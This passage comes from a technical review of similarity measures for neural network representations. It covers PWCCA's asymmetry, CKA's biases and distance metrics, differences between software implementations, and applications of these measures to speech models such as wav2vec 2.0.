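The Transformer results fit this explanation. All the layers have the same width, so none has an advantage, and there are many more inputs per neuron. PWCCA identified most sublayers correctly and beat linear CKA at three of the four recording points. The 2019 result is good evidence against using PWCCA to match layers of very different widths on limited data, but it does not show that canonical correlations generally fail to identify corresponding layers.

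The four recording points also show the effect of each invariance. One operation in a sublayer multiplies each neuron by its own learned constant. Mean CCA is invariant to this rescaling, so its accuracy is 85.3 per cent both before and after. PWCCA barely changes, from 88.5 to 88.9 per cent, but linear CKA rises from 78.6 to 95.6 per cent. After the rescaling, CKA also shows that attention sublayers resemble other attention sublayers more than feed-forward ones. This pattern was consistent across networks, but CCA cannot detect it at that point.

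Further evidence for CKA came from a convolutional network made eight times deeper by repeating its layers. According to CKA, more than half of its layers closely resembled the last one. Kornblith and colleagues checked this by training a simple classifier on each layer's activations. Accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. CKA also gave a sensible correspondence between layers of networks with different designs, which the other measures did not.

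### The width result with CKA

Kornblith and colleagues repeated the 2018 comparison of networks of different widths, again with ten networks per width. As width increased, CKA between networks of the same width approached 1, and it levelled off sooner in early layers than in later ones. Most networks were more similar to others of their own width than to the widest network in the study.

The rise in CKA with width confirms the direction of the PWCCA result, using a measure that weights variance differently. But the 2019 comparison is less strict because it used whole layers instead of equal samples of filters. Whole layers should become more alike as they widen, even without training. Comparing untrained networks of each width, as in the 2018 experiment, would show how much of the rise in CKA comes from learning.

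### Whether corresponding layers should match

The layer-matching test soon became standard. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) applies it to five separately trained copies each of the language models GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) uses ten networks of the original design to compare linear CKA with a new measure based on how layers respond to small input changes. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) also requires each layer to be most similar to itself within its own network. A method that connects two networks and trains the connection on their task failed both versions of the test.

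The test assumes that layers in the same position do the same work. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) call this an intuition and look for evidence for it in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They trained linear classifiers on the layers of BERT, a language model, and found that accuracy depends strongly on a layer's depth and only weakly on the random initial weights. This supports the assumption on average. But the initial weights still affect accuracy somewhat, and the test penalises a measure for detecting this difference. Later benchmarks therefore compare similarity scores with measured differences in performance.

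High accuracy in the test can also come from features that have little to do with what a layer represents. If every position counts as a neuron, the nine layers of the convolutional networks have only five different sizes. A method that compared only the number of neurons, and guessed among layers of equal size, would be right five times in nine on average, or 56 per cent, which is more than regression achieved. Layer size alone cannot explain CKA's 99.3 per cent, but the example shows that identifying a layer is a different task from measuring its similarity to another.

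A large difference in CKA does not always affect a network's performance. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* reports that a trained connection between two networks can preserve their performance even when its output has a much lower CKA with the activations it replaces.

### What a linear readout can extract

The dispute over invariance looks different if we ask what the layers allow a later stage to compute. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, derive both CCA and CKA from this question. Let z be a target with one value per input, such as whether each image contains a dog. A linear readout of X chooses its weights w to maximise

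z^T X w / n - (1/2) w^T G w

The first term rewards agreement with the target. The second is a cost, which depends on the choice of the matrix G. The best weights are w = G^(-1) X^T z / n, and they produce the readout

Xw = K_X z, with K_X = X G^(-1) X^T / n

Doing the same for Y gives K_Y z. The inner product of the two readouts measures how well they agree on this target. Harvey and colleagues average this inner product over random targets whose values are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then normalise the result to lie between 0 and 1.

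If G is the covariance matrix X^T X / n, the penalty depends only on the size of the readout's output. K_X then equals X (X^T X)^(-1) X^T, the projection onto the space that X spans, and for layers of equal width the normalised average is the mean squared canonical correlation. If G is a multiple of the identity matrix, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the readout's squared weights. K_X is then proportional to XX^T, and the normalised average is linear CKA.

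The two measures therefore differ in whether they discount information that can only be read out with large weights. Reading b from the layer X = (a, 0.01b) takes a weight of 100. CCA ignores the size of this weight and counts b as fully as a, while CKA hardly counts b. Linear invariance suits a researcher who wants to know whether information is available to a linear readout at all. CKA is better if the readout has to work with small weights, for instance because training penalises large ones. Intermediate choices of G give scores between the two.

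This scheme does not include PWCCA, but the regression identity gives its nearest equivalent. The targets are the neurons of X instead of random targets, and the readout from Y may use weights of any size. PWCCA combines the two positions, because scale matters in X, which supplies the projection weights, but not in Y.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, measured how much the permitted transformations matter. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers by fitting one layer to the other with a rotation, with a rotation and a common rescaling, or with any linear map plus a constant. The fit improved with each broader set of transformations, and some pairs that looked far apart under rotation were nearly identical under a general linear map. In fully connected networks, CKA closely followed the fit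 by rotation and rescaling (R² = 0.94), and SVCCA followed it less closely (R² = 0.65). Almudévar and Ortega conclude that there is no universal measure and that researchers have to decide which transformations to allow.

### Biases of CKA

CKA avoids the theorem on wide layers, but chance similarity affects it too. Take two unrelated layers, each with p uncorrelated Gaussian neurons of equal variance 1. The numerator |Y^T X|² adds up p² squared inner products with an expected value of about n each, or p²n in total. In the denominator, |X^T X|² contains p squared diagonal entries of about n² and roughly p² others of about n, which makes pn² + p²n. The same holds for Y, so

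chance level of CKA ≈ p²n / (pn² + p²n) = p / (n + p)

At ten inputs per neuron, the chance level is 0.09, only slightly below the 0.10 for mean squared CCA. It rises to 0.5 with as many neurons as inputs, and to 0.9 with nine times as many. Trained layers usually have a lower chance level than these figures, because a few strong patterns dominate them and p overstates their effective number of dimensions.

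*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) demonstrates the problem with random matrices and with brain recordings, where neurons or sensors often outnumber the stimuli. Uncorrected CKA made the recordings falsely appear to match many layers of a network about equally well. A debiased version removes the error caused by the limited number of inputs. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) corrects a second error, which arises when researchers record only some of a system's neurons.

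Similarities between inputs can also raise the score. Two images with nearly the same pixels tend to produce similar activations in any network, even an untrained one. Two random networks can therefore have a high CKA although they behave quite differently, as *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) points out. Its corrected score first adjusts for the similarities between the inputs.

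CKA's steep weighting by variance also makes it sensitive to strong, irrelevant noise. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) proves that adding such noise to one of two otherwise identical representations can push their CKA close to zero. For example, let X = (a, b) and Y = (a, b, 10c). Y contains all of X, so PWCCA is 1, but CKA is only 0.014 because c supplies almost all the variance of Y.

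Even one unusual input can have this effect. Two identical layers with 100 uncorrelated Gaussian neurons of equal variance and 10,000 inputs have a CKA of 1. Moving a single input very far away in one layer makes that input dominate the layer's similarity matrix, and CKA falls to about 0.001. At least 99 of the 100 canonical correlations are still exactly 1, because the move affects only one direction of the layer. PWCCA stays at about 0.99 if the weights come from the unmoved layer, but drops to roughly 0.4 if they come from the moved one.

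## Asymmetry: which layer supplies the weights, and how users average the two scores

Swapping X and Y leaves the canonical correlations rho_i unchanged, so the two PWCCA scores for a pair of layers differ only in their projection weights. Let alpha_i be the normalised weights from X and beta_i those from Y. Morcos and colleagues take the weights from the first layer only and note that the resulting asymmetry makes their measure a pseudo-distance.

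Let a, b and c again be centred, uncorrelated patterns of length 1, and take

X = (10a, b)

Y = (a, 10c)

The layers share *a*, which dominates X but is weak in Y. The canonical correlations are 1 for *a* and 0 for the pair formed by *b* and *c*.

| Weights from | Weight of the shared pattern | Weight of the unshared pattern | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 10/11 = 0.91 |
| Y | 1 | 10 | 1/11 = 0.09 |
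| Both, averaged | | | 0.50 |

The score weighted by X measures how much of X's activity has a linear counterpart in Y, which is nearly all of it. The score weighted by Y measures how much of Y's activity has a linear counterpart in X, which is very little. The symmetrised score of 0.5 describes neither layer, whereas the layers (a, b) and (a, c) have the same symmetrised score because they score 0.5 in each direction, with the shared pattern making up half of each layer. Mean CCA is also 0.5 for both pairs of layers, so averaging the two weighted scores cancels the effect of the weighting in this example.

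In general, the symmetrised score is again a weighted mean of the canonical correlations:

symmetrised PWCCA = (alpha_1 + beta_1)/2 × rho_1 + ... + (alpha_p + beta_p)/2 × rho_p

The two scores differ by the sum of the terms (alpha_i - beta_i) rho_i. Since the alpha_i and the beta_i each add up to 1, this difference cannot exceed rho_1 - rho_p, the gap between the largest and smallest canonical correlations. If all the correlations lie between 0.6 and 0.8, for example, the choice of which layer supplies the weights can change the score by at most 0.2. The two scores are equal if both layers distribute their activity over the canonical directions in the same proportions.

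Averaging also loses the X-weighted score's invariance to invertible maps of Y, so the symmetrised score can change under such maps of either layer. For example, shrinking the second neuron of Y from 10c to c leaves the score weighted by X at 0.91 but raises the one weighted by Y from 0.09 to 0.5, which raises the mean from 0.5 to 0.70. Rescaling every neuron to equal variance before the comparison can therefore change a symmetrised score considerably.

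### From two scores to one

The code that accompanies the 2018 paper, *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks*, uses the weights from one layer instead of averaging the two scores. It first drops neurons whose variance is close to zero, then takes the weights from the layer with fewer remaining neurons. In a tie, it uses the first argument. For layers of different widths, the order of the arguments therefore makes no difference, but the score describes only the narrower layer. In the example above, both layers have two neurons, so the score is either 0.91 or 0.09, depending on the order.

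Dead neurons, which give the same output for every input, can also change which layer supplies the weights. If two layers have 512 neurons each and three neurons in the second are dead, the second layer supplies the weights regardless of their order. In a series of comparisons between layers of equal width, the weights may come from the earlier layer in one comparison and the later layer in the next. Users can't tell which from the score alone. Ecco calls the same function but returns only the score, so its users don't see the weights. The owner archived the original repository in January 2023, so the rule is unlikely to change.

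Kornblith and colleagues symmetrised PWCCA for their layer-matching test by computing S + S^T, where S is the matrix of scores and S^T its transpose. The sum runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, but this doesn't affect which layer scores highest. The effect of adding the transpose depends on what the rows and columns of S stand for. If they list the same layers in the same order, transposing S swaps which layer supplies the weights. If the rows are layers of network A and the columns are layers of network B, the sum combines scores for different pairs of layers. For example, the entry in row 3 and column 7 adds the score for A's third layer and B's seventh to the score for A's seventh layer and B's third.

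Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, report the mean of the scores from the two directions. They call it "CCA similarity", which readers could easily mistake for mean CCA.

The R package repsim, documented in Kisung You's *Measures of Representational Similarity Across Models* (2025), has a PWCCA function that takes a list of representations and returns a symmetric table with a score for every pair. The manual mentions symmetrising for linear regression but doesn't explain how the PWCCA scores are made symmetric. The function may average the two scores for each pair, or it may compute each pair once and copy the score into both halves of the table. In the second case, the result could depend on the order of the list.

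### Layers of one model, before and after fine-tuning

Pasad and colleagues studied wav2vec 2.0, a speech model that learns from unlabelled recordings. They used the symmetrised score to compare different layers of the same model, and to compare the same layer before and after fine-tuning (further training for a particular task). In both cases the two layers have a natural order, so weighting by the earlier layer has a different meaning from weighting by the later one.

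Suppose X is an early layer and Y a later one. PWCCA weighted by X indicates how much of the early layer's activity a linear readout could still recover from the later layer. PWCCA weighted by Y indicates how much of the later layer's activity was already present in the early layer. In the example, the later layer keeps the dominant pattern a at a tenth of its original strength and adds a much stronger pattern c. Most of the early layer's activity can therefore still be recovered, although most of the later layer's activity is new. A graph of the symmetrised score would show only a drop to 0.5, which could also mean that half of the early layer's activity had disappeared.

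Fine-tuning raises the same problem. Compare a training run that replaces a faint pattern with a strong one and a run that replaces a strong pattern with a faint one:

| Change | Before | After | Weighted by the layer before | Weighted by the layer after | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pattern added | (10a, b) | (10a, 10c) | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Strong pattern lost | (10a, 10b) | (10a, c) | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

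To check whether fine-tuning destroyed existing features, a researcher should use the score weighted by the layer before fine-tuning. The mean of the two scores cannot distinguish adding features from losing them, and neither can CKA or any other symmetric measure, because swapping the two layers and relabelling the unshared patterns turns one row of the table into the other.

Averaging is easier to justify for two networks that differ only in their random initial weights. The networks have no natural order, and neither direction should give a higher score on average, so reporting the mean loses little. This argument doesn't extend to separately trained networks of different widths.

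### What averaging does not repair

Take a layer with one neuron and a layer with two:

X = (a)

Y = (a, 10c)

CCA produces only one pair of canonical variables here. Both are a, so their correlation is 1. The weight on this correlation is also 1 after normalising, whichever layer supplies it. PWCCA is therefore 1 in both directions, and so is the mean. Yet X explains only 1/101 of the variance of Y. The dominant pattern c has no effect on the score because the weights are normalised only over the canonical variables, not over everything in Y.

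According to Ecco's documentation, a score of 1 means that the two activation matrices are linear transformations of each other. In this example, a linear map can produce X from Y, but no linear map can produce Y from X.

The same issue affects comparisons between a model and external features. Pasad and colleagues compared the layers of wav2vec 2.0 with mel filter bank features, 80 numbers that describe how the energy in a short stretch of sound is spread over frequencies. A Transformer layer in the smaller model has 768 neurons. When the filter bank features supply the weights, PWCCA indicates how much of this acoustic description a linear readout could recover from the layer. When the layer supplies them, the score covers the layer's activity along only 80 canonical directions and ignores the remaining 688 dimensions, so even a score close to 1 would not show that the layer contains mainly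 this acoustic information.

One possible fix is to include the leftover directions in the weighted mean with a correlation of zero. For Y = (a, 10c), the weights would be 1 for a and 10 for c, and the score weighted by Y would fall to 1/11, or 0.09. In wider layers, however, the leftover directions are not unique, and their total weight depends on which ones the software picks. Squaring the inner products removes this dependence, and squaring the correlations as well gives the fraction of the variance explained by linear regression, which is 1/101 here.

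The 2018 code avoids this problem by taking the weights from the narrower layer, whose canonical variables span the whole layer. Averaging the two scores brings in the one weighted by the wider layer, for which the link with linear regression does not hold. Linear CKA does reflect the unshared pattern, giving X and Y a score of 0.01.

### Why a symmetric score is still not a distance

A distance should also satisfy the triangle inequality, which limits how far apart X and Z can be if both are close to Y:

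d(X, Z) ≤ d(X, Y) + d(Y, Z)

Clustering methods often rely on this property. Without it, two networks could both be close to the centre of a cluster and still be far from each other.

Three layers with one neuron each show that 1 - PWCCA can violate the triangle inequality. For single neurons, PWCCA is the absolute correlation, which is the same in both directions, so averaging doesn't change it. Suppose the neurons' centred activation vectors lie in a plane at angles of 0, 30 and 60 degrees. The distance between neighbouring neurons is 1 - cos 30° = 0.134. The distance from the first neuron to the last is 1 - cos 60° = 0.500, which is more than the 0.268 total of the two shorter distances.

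Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, repair mean CCA by using the angle itself. For layers of equal width, their distance is

theta(X, Y) = arccos( (rho_1 + ... + rho_p) / p )

In the single-neuron example, the two short distances are now 30 degrees each and the long one is 60 degrees, so the inequality holds.

To see why it holds in general, whiten each layer and divide the result by sqrt(p), which gives the matrices Q_X/sqrt(p) and Q_Y/sqrt(p). Written out as long lists of numbers, these are vectors of length 1. Now rotate the neurons of the second layer by an orthogonal matrix R to bring the vectors as close together as possible. The cosine of the angle between them is

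trace(Q_X^T Q_Y R) / p

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With the decomposition Q_X^T Q_Y = S D T^T, the trace equals the sum of the terms rho_i z_i, where the z_i are the diagonal entries of the orthogonal matrix T^T R S. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the sum is at most rho_1 + ... + rho_p, and R = T S^T reaches this maximum. The smallest possible angle is therefore theta(X, Y).

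Suppose we rotate Y into its best alignment with X, then rotate Z into its best alignment with the rotated Y. Angles between vectors of length 1 satisfy the triangle inequality, so the angle between X and the rotated Z is at most theta(X, Y) + theta(Y, Z). The second term is still theta(Y, Z) because rotating Y and Z together doesn't change the angle between them. A different rotation may align Z with X better, so theta(X, Z) is at most this sum.

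This proof requires mapping each layer into the common space on its own, independently of the layer it is compared with. PWCCA does not fit the scheme, because its weights depend on the canonical variables, and these change with the other layer. Taking the arccosine of symmetrised PWCCA does not help. Let d be a fourth uncorrelated pattern and take

X = (a, 0.01b), Y = (a, c), Z = (c, 0.01d)

The symmetrised score of X and Y is the mean of 0.99 and 0.50, or 0.745, which corresponds to an angle of 41.8 degrees. Y and Z have the same score and angle. But X and Z share nothing, so the angle between them is 90 degrees, which is more than the sum of the other two angles, 83.7 degrees.

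Unequal widths cause trouble even for mean CCA. The layer (a, c) scores 1 against both (a) and (c), which score 0 against each other. Williams and colleagues therefore bring layers to a common width, either by reducing them to their strongest patterns or by adding columns of zeros to the narrower one. If we whiten each layer at its own width and then add zeros, the cosine becomes

(rho_1 + ... + rho_p) / sqrt(p1 × p2)

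The angle from (a, c) to each of (a) and (c) is now 45 degrees, and the angle between (a) and (c) is 90 degrees. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) shows how to compute distances in this family directly from covariances, without adding zeros, and confirms that the triangle inequality still holds for networks of different sizes.

Violations also occur in real data. Williams and colleagues compared recordings from 48 mouse brain regions and found that 17 of the 1,128 pairs of regions were involved in at least one violation. Among 100,000 randomly sampled pairs of image classifiers, compared at their first layer, 10,128 were. These counts are for one minus the similarity score in a version without whitening, so they do not give the exact rate for CCA, but the cause is the same. For small angles, one minus the cosine grows with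 the square of the angle, so violations are most likely when many networks are close together. For the brain regions, using one minus the cosine instead of the angle also changed the hierarchical clustering, and the two cluster trees were about 85 per cent similar.

The family of metrics has a setting, also called alpha, that controls how much the scale of the activity matters. At alpha = 0 each layer is fully whitened, which gives the arccosine of mean CCA. At alpha = 1 there is no whitening, and only rotations can align the layers. Values in between whiten each layer partially. Williams and colleagues consider partial whitening necessary in practice because the covariance matrices are often close to singular.

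Williams (2022) provides the metrics in the netrep software package and recommends starting with alpha = 1, which applies no whitening. The scale of both layers then matters, and the result is symmetric by construction. For example, X = (a) and Y = (a, 10c) are identical according to PWCCA, but the angle between them at alpha = 1 is 84 degrees. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) instead uses alpha = 0, after mapping every layer to 100 dimensions, because the wider invariance makes layers of different shapes and types easier to compare.

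### Differences between implementations

Programs that compute PWCCA also differ in how they calculate the weights. The 2018 algorithm applies Gram–Schmidt to the canonical variables h_i, which have one value per input. In November 2021, a user of anatome, a Python library for comparing representations, asked why it orthonormalises the CCA combination instead of the canonical vectors. The combination consists of the canonical weights w_i, which have one value per neuron. For X = (10a, b), these weights are (0.1, 0) and (0, 1). Rescaling them to length 1 turns the projections into 10a and b, so the projections' inner products with the neurons are 100 and 1 instead of 10 and 1.

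The Python library spectre weights each direction by the sum of the squared values of its canonical variable, and always takes the weights from the first argument, according to the source code in *Metrics Similarity*. The neurons affect the weights only through a common factor, which cancels when the weights are normalised. In spectre's *Compute Cca*, the canonical variables come from a generalised eigenvalue problem. If the solver scales them to equal variance, as is usual, all the weights are equal and the score is mean CCA, much as with the formula of Gröger and colleagues.

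A test with four inputs can reveal which rule a program follows. Let

a = (1, 1, -1, -1)/2, b = (1, -1, 1, -1)/2, c = (1, -1, -1, 1)/2

These vectors are centred, uncorrelated and of length 1. For X = (10a, b) and Y = (a, 10c), a program that takes the weights from its first argument should return:

| Rule for the weights | X first | Y first |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute inner products of canonical variables with neurons (2018) | 0.91 | 0.09 |
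| Squared inner products of canonical variables with neurons | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Absolute inner products after orthonormalising the canonical weights | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Squared values of canonical variables scaled to equal variance | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A program that follows the 2018 formula and averages the scores from the two directions also returns 0.50 in both columns. Replacing Y with (a, c) distinguishes it from a program that uses equal weights, because the averaged score becomes 0.70 while equal weights still give 0.50.

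Since the same pair of layers can score anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99, a paper that uses PWCCA should report:

- the score in each direction, or at least which layer supplied the weights and how the authors combined the scores
- the formula for the weights, including whether it uses absolute values or squares and which matrix the program orthonormalises
- the width of each layer, the number of neurons left after any removal, and the number of inputs
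- any processing before CCA, such as rescaling neurons, averaging over image positions or adding a constant to the covariance matrices
- the name and version of the software

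## Use on language and speech models, 2019 to 2026

A PWCCA score measures how similar two layers are but doesn't identify the information they share. To identify it, researchers began comparing layers with quantities they already understood, such as the word a speaker is saying or the energy of a sound at each frequency. Most of this work concerns speech models, but it builds on a study of text.

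### Three training tasks for text models

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, followed the representation of each token (a word or part of a word) from the bottom layer of a Transformer to the top. They compared models trained on three tasks: translation, left-to-right language modeling (predicting each token from the ones before it), and masked language modeling (filling in hidden tokens).

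In both kinds of language model, the top layer directly predicts a token. For translation, *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* examines only the encoder, which processes the source sentence. The encoder's top layer passes information to a decoder, which produces the translation.

Voita and colleagues used PWCCA and also estimated mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. They did this by sorting the activations into clusters and counting how often each cluster occurred with each input token. Left-to-right models gradually lose information about the past as they form a prediction. Masked models first take in the surrounding text and partly lose the token's identity, then recreate it in the top layers. Translation encoders also refine their representations with context, but Voita and colleagues note that they do less processing.

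A fall in PWCCA similarity between layers shows only that the representation has changed. Identifying what it has lost requires comparing it with something known, in this case the input token.

### The layers of wav2vec 2.0

Pasad and colleagues applied this approach to the speech model wav2vec 2.0 in 2021. The model divides a recording into short frames and processes them with convolutional layers, then with 12 Transformer layers in the smaller version or 24 in the larger one. The Transformer layers let every frame take in information from the whole recording. The model is trained to distinguish the true content of a masked stretch of sound from several false candidates.

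The researchers first compared each Transformer layer with the output of the convolutional layers. Similarity fell towards the middle of the model and rose again towards the top, much as in the two stages of the masked language model. The training task may explain this, since the top layers have to identify a piece of the input. The last two layers often broke the pattern, but not when the researchers masked parts of the recordings, as in training, and compared only the masked segments.

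They then compared the layers with three outside representations. Mel filter bank features describe the sound itself. Acoustically grounded word embeddings are vectors that lie close together for words that sound alike. GloVe embeddings are learned from text and lie close together for words with related meanings.

| Outside quantity | Most similar layers, 12-layer model | Most similar layers, 24-layer model |
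|---|---|---|
| Mel filter bank features | Last convolutional and first Transformer layers | Last convolutional and first Transformer layers |
| Embeddings based on sound | Around 6 and 7 | Around 11 and again around 18 and 19 |
| GloVe embeddings | 7 and 8 | 14 to 16 |

Pasad and colleagues conclude that the layers move from sound through pronunciation to meaning, and then partly back. The evidence for meaning is the weakest. Every occurrence of a word has the same GloVe vector, so a layer that identifies the word linearly can also predict its vector, whether or not it encodes any meaning. The researchers therefore had good reason to check as well whether distances between words in a layer matched human judgements of similarity. Layer 15 of the larger model matched them best. It did better than comparisons based on spelling or sound, but not better than embeddings trained specifically to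 capture meaning.

The scores are probably too high, because the 2021 study fitted the canonical weights and measured the correlations on the same data. The word comparisons used about 4,800 spoken words. With a sample of that size, a 768-neuron layer of pure noise would score about 0.40. This inflation can't explain the peaks, since all the Transformer layers of a model have the same width.

Fine-tuning for speech recognition changed the upper layers most. Similarity to the input had previously risen towards the top, but after fine-tuning it kept falling. One cannot tell from a symmetrised score whether a layer gained or lost information, but mutual information with word labels rose in layers 19 to 24 of the larger model. Information about individual speech sounds did not increase as consistently.

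Pasad and colleagues suspected that the top layers were a poor starting point for speech recognition, so they reset the top one to three layers of the smaller model to random values before fine-tuning. With ten minutes of labelled speech, resetting three layers lowered the word error rate on clean recordings from 49.0 to 44.1 per cent. With ten hours, resetting one layer lowered it only from 11.3 to 10.9 per cent. These results are stronger evidence than the similarity scores alone, because the researchers changed the model and measured the effect on its performance.

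### What a score against labels means

Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative Layer-wise Analysis of Self-supervised Speech Models*, also used PWCCA for labels such as the identity of a word or a phone (a single speech sound), which they encoded as one-hot vectors. With 39 phones, each example has a vector of 39 numbers, with a 1 in the position for its phone and 0 everywhere else.

A linear projection of these rows assigns one number to each phone, so every example of the same phone gets the same value. The projection that best matches a canonical variable h_i of the layer therefore replaces each value of h_i with the average for its phone. This gives

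rho_i² = variance of h_i between phones / total variance of h_i

For example, suppose two phones are equally common, h_i averages 1 for one and -1 for the other, and its variance within each phone is 1. The variance between phones is then also 1, so the total variance is 2 and rho_i is 0.71. For rho_i to be 1, h_i would have to be the same for every example of a given phone.

The 39 columns always add up to 1, so one of them is redundant after centring and there are at most 38 nonzero canonical correlations. The redundancy also means the covariance matrix of the labels has no inverse, a problem the researchers solve by adding a small constant to its diagonal.

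A high mean CCA score means that the layer separates the phones along many directions. The first correlation, rho_1, is much less informative on its own. Pasad found that it was high in every layer, for both phones and words, and explained that one class that is easy to tell from the rest is enough to make it high. If a layer isolated one phone perfectly and carried no other phone information, rho_1 would be 1, but mean CCA would be only 1/38, or about 0.03.

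Using labels also changes what the projection weights measure. The 2018 code computes the weights from the 39 label columns, because there are fewer of them than neurons in the layer. The score then ignores how strongly the layer varies along each direction, so a faint distinction between phones counts as much as a strong one. The weights depend instead on how many phones a direction separates. If all phones are equally common, a direction that separates one phone from the other 38 gets about a third of the weight of one that splits them into two nearly equal groups.

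### Comparing models and predicting performance

The 2022 study covered eleven speech models, which allowed a better test of whether the training task shapes the layers. The small versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT learned from the same 960 hours of speech, but wav2vec 2.0 identifies local sound features, while HuBERT predicts cluster labels derived from an intermediate layer. HuBERT's top layers returned less clearly towards the input than those of wav2vec 2.0, and its phone and word information was concentrated in higher layers. Pasad added Whisper, which learns from written transcripts, in a 2025 thesis. Whisper's word scores rose through to the last encoder layer.

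In 2022, Pasad and colleagues also tested whether PWCCA scores predict how useful a layer is. They kept wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT unchanged and trained a small prediction model on each layer for tasks such as recognising speech or classifying a speaker's intent. They ranked the layers by their PWCCA scores with word labels and by their performance on each task. Across ten combinations of model and task, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings.

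A common alternative is to train a prediction model on a weighted sum of all layers and treat each layer's learned weight as a measure of its importance. Although these weights were fitted to the task, their rank correlation with the performance of individual layers averaged only 0.66. In speech recognition, the best single layer beat the weighted sum by a relative 4 to 9 per cent for three of the models.

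For tasks that depend on meaning, the best layer was always among the three with the highest word scores. For recognising phones or words, it was among the top six, which is half the layers of a small model, so the scores narrow the choice less. Layers 22 and 24 of the large wav2vec 2.0 model had phone scores of about 0.6, but training a speech recogniser on them failed to converge.

*Analysis of Self-supervised Speech Models on Children's Speech and Infant Vocalizations* (Li, Hasegawa-Johnson and McElwain, 2024) reports a similar link for children's speech. Before fine-tuning, the models had high phone scores for adults and for children aged 8 to 10, but low scores for children aged 1 to 4. Fine-tuning on the youngest children's speech failed unless the models were first trained on adult speech, and even then the phone error rate was about 60 per cent. Label errors may partly explain the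 low scores, because software located the phones in the recordings and toddlers' speech is hard to align.

Pasad chose PWCCA because it needs no variance threshold, and tested in the thesis how much the choice of measure matters. The test used small and large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and data2vec. All variants of CCA gave similar patterns across layers, except the one that uses only the first correlation, and Pasad recommends either PWCCA or plain mean CCA. The main findings about speech models therefore do not seem to depend on projection weighting.

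When Pasad pooled the layers of all six models, PWCCA generally rose steadily with task performance. A linear classifier was often near its maximum accuracy for layers whose task performance differed considerably. CKA never exceeded 0.4 for phones and words, and it varied widely among layers that performed well. PWCCA was less reliable for phones than for words, mainly because of the data2vec models. One run of PWCCA on word labels took 4.3 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.6 seconds for CKA and 85 seconds for the linear classifier.

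The choice of tasks may favour PWCCA over CKA because three of the four prediction models were linear. A linear readout, like CCA, can use large weights to recover a faint pattern.

### Held-out data and averaging over segments

From 2022 on, Pasad and colleagues used cross-validation to keep chance correlations from raising the scores. They divided each set of about 7,000 phone or word examples into ten parts. They used eight parts to fit the canonical weights, one to choose the small constants for the covariance matrices, and one to measure the correlations. They repeated this three times on each of three sets of examples and averaged the nine scores. Li and colleagues fitted the weights on nine parts and tested on the tenth, then averaged over three tests.

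For unrelated data, the expected correlation on the held-out part is zero. When there is a real relation, held-out scores tend to be too low because the fitted weights are imprecise. For example, suppose a layer of 768 neurons and one outside variable have Gaussian data and a true canonical correlation of 0.5. Without the added constants, fitting on 5,600 examples would give a correlation of about 0.59 on those examples and about 0.41 on new ones. The held-out data also has to be independent of the training data, which it would not be if neighbouring frames of a recording, which are nearly identical, were split between the two parts.

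Pasad later found the same patterns across layers with and without cross-validation, and suggested that the extra computation may be unnecessary. Skipping cross-validation is reasonable when comparing layers within one model, but riskier when comparing models of different widths.

The speech studies also averaged frames before comparing them with labels. For a phone, they used only the middle third, because neighbouring sounds affect how a phone begins and ends. For a word, they usually averaged all its frames. Averaging gives one row per phone or word, but it limits the comparison to information inside that segment. A Transformer layer can move information about a word to frames elsewhere in the recording, so a lower score may mean the model has moved the information rather than lost it.

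### Random models and principal components

Cross-validation does not remove similarity that comes from the input or the network's design. A model with random parameters provides a baseline for that similarity. In the 2022 study, the layers of a random model hardly differed from one another, so the rises and falls in the trained models must have come from training. The random convolutional layers did show some trend in their similarity to filter bank features. Pasad and colleagues attribute this trend to the design of those layers, which resembles the filtering that produces the features.

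Zhang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Speech Translation by Cross-modal Multi-grained Contrastive Learning*, used a random model as a baseline for judging how closely a speech translation model resembled a text translation model. They averaged each sentence's activations over time and computed PWCCA between every pair of encoder layers. Even the random model had some similarity to the text model, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to their limited data and to the rich acoustic information already in the wav2vec 2.0 features fed into the model. A baseline of Gaussian noise of the same size would have measured only the effect of limited data.

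In an ordinary speech translation model, only the last two of six layers were most similar to the top layer of the text model, compared with the last four under the new training method. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more layers had learned meaning. But the new method trains the speech encoder's output to match the text encoder's, so greater similarity is expected. The random baseline cannot show whether the shared information is meaning, and the claim that the top text layer represents meaning is an assumption.

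Mallat, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection*, reduced the number of dimensions instead. They studied how WavLM, a speech model trained partly on noisy recordings, helps distinguish real voices from synthetic ones. For each recording, they took the mean and standard deviation of each of the 768 neurons, which gave 1,536 numbers, and kept the 50 principal components with the most variance. They compared the components with 17 acoustic features and averaged the scores from both directions.

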